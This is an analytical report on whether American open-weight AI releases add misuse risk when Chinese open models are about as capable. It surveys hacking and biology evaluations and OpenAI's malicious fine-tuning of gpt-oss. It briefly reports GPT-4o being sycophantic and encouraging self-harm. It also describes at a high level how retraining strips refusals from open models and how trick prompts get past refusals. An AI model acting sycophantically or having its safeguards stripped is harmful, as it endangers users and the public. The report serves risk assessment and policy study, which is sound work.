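# Marginal misuse risk of American open-weight AI models when Chinese ones are about as capable

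## What does it mean for an open model to add risk?

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people reach it only through a website, app or programming interface that the developer controls. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, and other American companies released open models in 2025 and 2026. By then Chinese developers had already released capable open models, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM.

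Someone might misuse an open-weight model to break into computer systems or to help make a biological weapon. How much an American release adds to that danger depends on what the same person could already do without it, for instance with a Chinese model. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk of the release.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged open-weight models and let each developer decide whether to release them. It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and to assess the capabilities and security flaws of adversaries' systems.

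### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones: more people get access, users can customise the model more freely, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use.

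A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy, but everyone who already has the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024),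 a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and ban customers who abuse the service. Users of an open model choose which software to run, so they can leave out the filters. They can also remove the refusals, which are trained into the weights, by training the model further. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and they think developers can at best make safeguards onerous to remove.

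Not every attacker needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one competent team can remove them and republish the model for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which makes GLM and is one of the Chinese developers in question. But the framework adds that serving and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors.

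People can also get past the safeguards on closed models, either by finding prompts that avoid refusals or by using the retraining services that some developers sell. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, but NTIA judged it considerable because a closed developer can respond to these methods and an open developer mostly cannot. The capability that matters in an open model is therefore what remains after someone removes its safeguards.

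### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability, whoever supplies it. Marginal risk is the part that a given release adds. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in much the same way.

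An open language model can, for example, produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Someone who looks only at the output will call the model dangerous. But the same information is on the public internet, and someone who notices this may conclude that the model adds no risk. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement over open models comes from people answering different questions in this way.

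NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard in July 2024, when it advised President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. It reasoned that the government should not put tighter rules on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Even when a release has zero marginal risk, the absolute risk may already be too high and still need to be addressed.

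Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for working out the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse. One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws an attacker could exploit.

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
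2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also have a natural advantage, in that one unpatched flaw is enough.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, pay outsiders to report bugs, and run the same detection tools themselves.
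4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to whatever is new. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, which helps the people who patch software.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would see no dramatic shift in the balance between attack and defence as models improved.

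In February 2024, they concluded that the marginal risk was low, a conclusion that depends heavily on the assumption about attack and defence. Two years later, Casper and colleagues cited reports from closed developers that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds, and estimates that open models were only six to twelve months behind. The earlier conclusion is therefore weak evidence about current models. The list of steps remains more useful because it shows which assumption to recheck.

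Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to sexualised fake images of real people, and there they did find considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill make them on a laptop or even a phone, and had already caused documented harm. When the team checked seven earlier studies of different misuses against the framework, six had left at least one step incomplete. That did not make those studies wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk.

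The framework's designers acknowledge that it cannot identify dangers nobody has thought of and that it offers no way to weigh the marginal risk of a release against its benefits.

### Three baselines

Any figure for marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is what the assessor compares the release with. The usual baselines are a world without AI, the closed models that people can already pay to use, and the open models that they can already download.

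Suppose an American company publishes an open model that finds 40 of the 100 flaws planted in a test program. Assume, for simplicity, that a stronger tool finds every flaw a weaker one finds. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Flaws an attacker could already find | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only fuzzers and similar tools | 10 | 30 |
| A closed model whose safeguards get in the attacker's way | 30 | 10 |
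| The best open model so far, from a Chinese developer | 45 | 0 |

One model, tested once, is a large addition, a modest one or none at all.

Each row addresses a reasonable question. The comparison with no AI shows how much AI in general changes what attackers can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains a serious attempt at this comparison for several kinds of attack, including ransomware against small firms. It estimates the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, then estimates what changes when all of them use it fully. This is valuable for planning defences, but a government or developer cannot use it to determine whether one more model makes any difference.

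The closed-model row is the least stable, because it depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. The closed model in the example might find 70 flaws for an honest customer. If an attacker could pass for one, the baseline would rise from 30 to 70 and the open release would add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues think this is a real possibility in cybersecurity, where requests to look for flaws are usually legitimate and developers have trouble telling criminals from security engineers.

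Chinese models become relevant when an American model's risk is compared with that of other open models. Kapoor and colleagues mostly asked about open models as a class, for which the relevant comparison is with closed models and older tools. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The American model in the example does not meet the last condition. NTIA included that condition because restricting weights works best before a model is released, so a government considering a restriction needs to know how much risk the next model would add to that from models already out.

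AI companies have not settled on a baseline for measuring added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their published safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the comparison is with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The choice matters because some companies allow themselves to lower their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

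With open models as the baseline, there is a simple way to measure what a release adds. The open frontier is the highest capability that any open-weight model offers in a given domain at a given date. In that domain,

added capability = max(0, score of the new model − score of the open frontier).

If the best existing open model scores 50, a new one that scores 55 adds 5 points of capability, and one that scores 48 adds nothing. The comparison has to be made separately for each domain, because a model that is well behind in cybersecurity still adds risk if it is slightly ahead in biology. A general ranking of models may not show this at all. Both scores should come from models without working safeguards, after a similar effort to get the most out of each, because a model that refuses harmful requests would otherwise look less capable than it is.

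This measures capability but doesn't directly measure harm. Five more points on a biology test may change nothing if would-be attackers lack laboratory equipment and practical skill, both of which NTIA mentions as barriers, but could matter a great deal if the improvement gets amateurs past the step that used to stop them. The size of the underlying danger also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Test scores also leave out practical matters such as how easily an attacker can retrain a model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this omission in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, their account of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

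### The argument about Chinese models

*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a Just Security commentary on American policy after the release of DeepSeek-R1, says that the marginal risk of releasing an open model may be low if comparable ones already exist. Applied to the American releases of 2025 and 2026, this general reasoning becomes an argument with two premises.

- Premise 1: Chinese open models that are equally or more capable in the dangerous domains are already available.
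- Premise 2: Attackers can use those Chinese models.
- Conclusion: An American open release therefore adds little risk.

Premise 1 is a claim about the most capable open models, and tests can settle much of it. The relevant questions are who leads, by how much in dangerous skills, what OpenAI found before it released gpt-oss, and what the American releases of 2026 added. Any answer applies only at the time it is given, because the premise fails if American open models take the lead, even if it was sound a few months earlier.

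Anyone can download the Chinese models, but for premise 2 to hold, attackers must be able to use them about as well as the American ones. An American model with a lower score might still help an attacker more if it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to retrain, so a model might add risk without being more capable. The added risk may also depend on the attacker. Just Security observes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups rely more on open ones. A new open model from either country may therefore make almost no difference to such a state.

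The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the Chinese models would be just as good if American companies behaved differently. If Chinese developers learn from American models, or publish their own in response to American releases, then part of the baseline is an effect of American conduct, and subtracting all of it understates the American contribution.

The conclusion also applies to only one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall, so the argument could be right about every release without establishing how much risk the releases add in total.

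## Who leads in open models, and by how much in dangerous skills?

Chinese developers have had the most capable open-weight models since about the start of 2025. Their lead over American open models in general ability was small at the end of 2025 and large by July 2026. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that the best open model at hacking was Chinese, but the only American models they published scores for were closed. There is hardly any public evidence on how much the Chinese models of 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon.

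### How the lead passed from Meta to Chinese developers

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, included a timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. The timeline starts with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Of its eight entries for 2023 and 2024, four are Meta's Llama models, two are from Mistral AI in France and two are from DeepSeek. Of the ten entries since then, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

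Lambert chose the models himself, and he thinks the United States has become too closed. But other accounts also describe the lead moving from American to Chinese developers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama. Meta's lead lasted until about July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek published V3 that December and R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 family followed in April.

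In July 2025 the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.AI released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, respectively. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and scored 65.8% on a test of fixing faults in real software, against 54.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. No American company had an open model of that standard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became the best American open model when it came out in August. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, placed it behind both DeepSeek's updated R1 and the largest Qwen3, though it is much smaller than either (quoted in Willison, 2025).

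Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. It sometimes changes the tests, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 in July 2026 and 44 in October, although the model had not changed. The table below therefore compares models only within the same version of the index. It also includes one ranking based on users' votes.

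| Date and measure | Best Chinese open model | Best American open model | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Chatbot Arena votes | GLM-4.6: 1442 | gpt-oss-120b: 1368 | 74 |
| December 2025, Intelligence Index | Kimi K2 Thinking: 66 | gpt-oss-120b: 59 | 7 |
| Mid-July 2026, Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2: 51 | Inkling: 41 | 10 |
| End of July 2026, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3: 57 | Inkling: 41 | 16 |

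Both rows for December 2025 come from one table by Meinhardt and colleagues. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, 22 Chinese releases ranked above gpt-oss-120b. GLM-4.6's 74-point lead means that voters would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. But only three of those 22 scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which became the leading open model in November according to Artificial Analysis (2025), was 7 points ahead, and two versions of Qwen3 were 3 points ahead.

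People vote for answers they like, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game leaderboards based on these votes. The index is a better guide to whether a model can do difficult technical work. On the index, American and Chinese open models were nearly equal at the end of 2025, with a modest Chinese lead at the very top.

### The Chinese lead in 2026

Near parity did not last. Z.AI released GLM-5 in February 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the three leading open models in late April were all Chinese and about a week old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60.

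Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, then released Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company posted the full weights on 15 July and aimed for a model that customers could adapt rather than one that topped the rankings. According to NeuronFeed, Inkling scored 41, which made it the best American open model, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38. GLM-5.2, which was already available to download, scored 51.

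The Chinese lead soon grew, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, having announced the model on 16 July (Willison, 2026). Until then Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model and did not count towards the open frontier. It scored 57, which was 16 points ahead of Inkling and three behind the best closed model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also gives the three-point gap. The best Chinese open model was thus much closer to America's closed models than to its open ones.

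GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking skills. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the version of the index then in use. Willison lists only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it, at 58. A slightly later kv.by report, *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also puts two other closed models one point above Kimi. Moonshot posted the weights in early November.

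The main American models to compare with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are Inkling and Muse Spark Open. Meta had returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open by the time of Lambert's lecture. Chinese models still hold the top four places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which ranks open models with more than 150 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 lead, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

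The next change may come from Z.AI again. It launched GLM-5.4 in November. Willison notes that the company had not yet released the weights and promised to do so only after "completing necessary safety hardening".

### Models small enough for one computer

The largest of these models are impractical for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than any consumer graphics card can hold. The ranking of smaller models also matters, because an attacker without a data centre would have to use one of them or rent computing power.

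In August 2025, American models led among those that could run on one machine, even though China led overall. Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card. Someone limited to one machine could therefore get a better model from OpenAI than from any Chinese developer.

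A year later the order had changed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably specified laptop. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an American open model of similar size, had scored 29 in July. Artificial Analysis revised the index slightly between those dates, but that can explain only a little of the 23-point difference. Thinking Machines' smaller model, Inkling Small, has 276 billion parameters and scored 40. When it came out, no open model of its size or smaller had scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, but Qwen 3.8 27B soon did.

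Mozilla estimated in September that the best model that could run on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the best model available. Qwen 3.8 27B's score suggests that the gap was already much smaller.

American developers still do well at some sizes. In November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on a newer and much harder version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), no model with as few active parameters, the ones a model uses for each piece of text it processes, scores higher. The order among small models has therefore been less stable than the order at the top, and a claim that Chinese models lead needs to specify the hardware as well as the date.

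None of these scores directly measures a dangerous skill. Artificial Analysis lists nine parts in version 5.0.1 of the index, covering office work, programming, physics and factual knowledge, among other things, but none tests whether a model can break into a network or make a pathogen. Being good at programming probably helps models with hacking, as it does people, but testers have to measure hacking directly to find out how much.

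### UK AISI's study of hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison of this kind in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out.

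For each, the testers looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months. UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting a website or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI graded them by the human experience they normally call for:

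- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

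The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. UK AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

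GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range of 4 to 7 months.

UK AISI gives the range results less weight than the short tasks because it has few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. An attacker with some expertise might get around the second problem by breaking the job into parts.

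The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. At the advertised prices, one run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra runs help an attacker whose model sometimes succeeds, but not one whose model always gets stuck at the same step.

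The figures probably understate what the Chinese models can do, because UK AISI made no special effort at elicitation (improving a model's performance with better instructions, tools or further training). It expects this to have only a slight effect on the results, although a determined attacker could spend months on elicitation. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but the testers asked again, so refusals hardly affected the results.

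The lag of 4 to 7 months was also measured by matching the two Chinese models to older closed models. In April 2026 two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI cautioned that this lag did not predict how soon an open model would catch up with them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

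UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly ran two tests on the next candidate, Kimi K3, while it was still available only through Moonshot's service. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 vulnerabilities found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about a vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each milestone: making the program crash, reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running any code the attacker chooses. A model can therefore score 30% without fully exploiting 30% of the vulnerabilities.

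Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American closed models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was starkest at the last milestone, which the leading American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 reached for none.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs.

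One success in ten matters more than the average result because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success, though a single success is a poor basis for estimating the rate. Real networks would be harder to attack than the range, which has no defenders or security software, and where nothing happens when a model does something that would set off an alarm. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

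These tests were preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run, and the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models, so the 76.2% figure measures what those models can do rather than what the public could get from them.

The results also show that models with similar general scores can differ widely in dangerous skills. In the same month, Kimi K3 was three points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index but scored less than half as high as the leading closed models on ExploitBench.

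### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The open models released since then appear to be much better at hacking, but most of the evidence comes from their developers. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice what the institutes had measured for GLM-5.2 but well below the 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports Z.AI's figures for CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. If these figures are right, the best open model had caught up with Mythos 5 in finding flaws but not in turning them into attacks.

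Developers may choose favourable settings when testing their own models, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that CAISI has found many models performing differently in independent tests. According to Willison, Anthropic's security researchers independently tested GLM-5.3 and other models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal test of attacks on compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

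Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM, so it is not a disinterested tester either. A difference between 4% and 6% on 100 tasks could easily be chance. The difference between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 is more informative, because it suggests that an open model had gained a skill that open models lacked two months earlier. On this one test, GLM-5.3, from August, came close to the advance made by Mythos Preview, from April, about four months later.

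Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are higher still. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces the company's table, in which the model scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If these figures are taken at face value, the best open model in November was about where the leading closed models had been in July. But Moonshot and the two institutes may have set up the test differently, so the comparison is only rough.

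Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from both stages of training for the version it released openly, kv.by reports, because it believes open models should not extend what attackers can do. On Moonshot's internal test, which uses recently discovered flaws in Linux and other common software, the original model solved 90.5% of the tasks and the open version 81.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%.

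Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was in effect working out the marginal risk of its own model. The original version would have raised the top score among open models on this test by 4.8 points, while the version Moonshot released did not raise it at all.

The margin is tiny, though. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks, on which the three results would be 19, 17 and 18. On ExploitBench, by contrast, the open version is 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3, the only other open model with a score in Moonshot's table. Removing the training material made the model less capable but left it far above Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% of the tasks on the internal test.

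### Two different gaps

Most published comparisons are between Chinese open models and American closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI also combines many tests into a common scale, the Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from June 2026, scored 150.1 (margin of error 147 to 156), almost exactly the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Pro from October 2025. According to Mozilla, Epoch finds that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

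Defenders can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long they have before a capability that exists only behind a company's safeguards becomes available to everyone. The marginal risk of an American open release depends instead on how much more capable it is than the best open model already available.

Suppose, for example, that Kimi K3, which scores 32.2 on ExploitBench, is the best open model. An American open model that scores 30 would add no capability, and one that scores 45 would add 12.8 points. The leading closed models average 76.2 whether or not either model is released. Their 44-point lead over Kimi K3 would become added capability only if an American company published the weights of a model that good.

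The wide gap to closed models is therefore not evidence that American open releases are either dangerous or harmless. Finding out would require testing the best American and Chinese open models in the same way, and neither institute published such a comparison in July. Both called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open model as of June, which implies that American open models were behind it but doesn't show by how much.

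That judgement predates Inkling, which Thinking Machines released on 15 July. The baseline then was GLM-5.2, which scored 10 points higher than Inkling on the Intelligence Index. Twelve days later, Kimi K3 became the baseline, and it was further ahead on the index and also better at hacking. It would be surprising if Inkling had beaten either model in cybersecurity, but general scores can't rule that out, because they were a poor guide to Kimi K3's hacking skills.

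### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. UK AISI's study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 cover only cybersecurity, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. CAISI did include biology in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models' safeguards did.

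That finding covers which questions GLM-5.2 will answer, but it doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. Users can remove an open model's refusals, so its biology knowledge matters more than what it refuses to answer.

Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes one biology test, BioMysteryBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 80.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 80.0 and GLM-5.3 79.6, while the three American closed models in the table scored between 78.9 and 81.9. The Chinese open models therefore did about as well on this test as the best closed ones. If the scores hold up, an American open model could add little to what Chinese open models already offer in the skills that BioMysteryBench measures.

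But these are a developer's own figures, and a general biology score does not measure how much a model would help someone obtain, grow or release a pathogen. A test of that would ask the model about the practical obstacles in such work, or compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. As of November 2026, there appear to be no public results from either kind of test for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models on biology before releasing it, but those models date from 2025.

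The evidence that equally capable Chinese models are already available is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. The general ability of the 2026 Chinese models suggests they may well match or exceed American open models in dangerous biology too, but Kimi K3's hacking results are a reason to be cautious about that inference.

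## What did OpenAI find before it released gpt-oss?

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, when Chinese developers already had the most capable open models. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, the retrained model beat three Chinese open models by a few points on some tests and fell behind two of them on another. OpenAI concluded that the release would add at most slightly to what people could do with open models. In hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, one of its own closed models, so it did not measure what gpt-oss added beyond the Chinese models.

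The gpt-oss release is still the best-documented test of the argument that an American open model adds little risk when comparable Chinese models are already available.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested it for the company by removing its refusals, training it for harmful tasks and measuring the result. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will remove the refusals and may then train the model for the harmful task.

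OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own best training methods. It did this only for gpt-oss-120b, not for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. OpenAI stated its own, but they don't quite match the danger it was trying to rule out. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. But few novices have a million dollars for computing or know how to retrain a model.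 The test makes more sense if someone skilled retrains the model and novices download the result. Wallace and colleagues treat their scores as an estimate of the most that a novice could get out of gpt-oss.

They made three versions of the model:

- **Refusal-free:** They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability stayed about the same.
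- **Biology:** They also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist biology material.
- **Hacking:** They trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

For comparison, OpenAI used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese and among the best open models then available. It tested these models without modifying them, and used trick prompts to get answers when they refused. For biology, it also used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

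Refusals can badly distort this kind of comparison. In later testing by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, the closed models Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35% to 90% of the questions in two biology tests.

### Biology scores

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. Wallace and colleagues report these scores, in per cent. The Chinese models and the refusal-free version of gpt-oss had no web access, while o3 and the biology version of gpt-oss could search the web.

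| Test | gpt-oss, refusal-free | gpt-oss, biology version | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 67.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

**Tacit Knowledge** consists of multiple-choice questions about what specialists learn on the job and rarely write down, covering each stage of making a biological weapon. The biology version of gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but none reached 80%, the score of the scientists' most common answer to each question.

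Wallace and colleagues write that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on this test. That looks like a mistake, because o3 scores 1.2 points higher in their chart. Zhang reads the chart the same way, and OpenAI also names o3 as the best model on the test.

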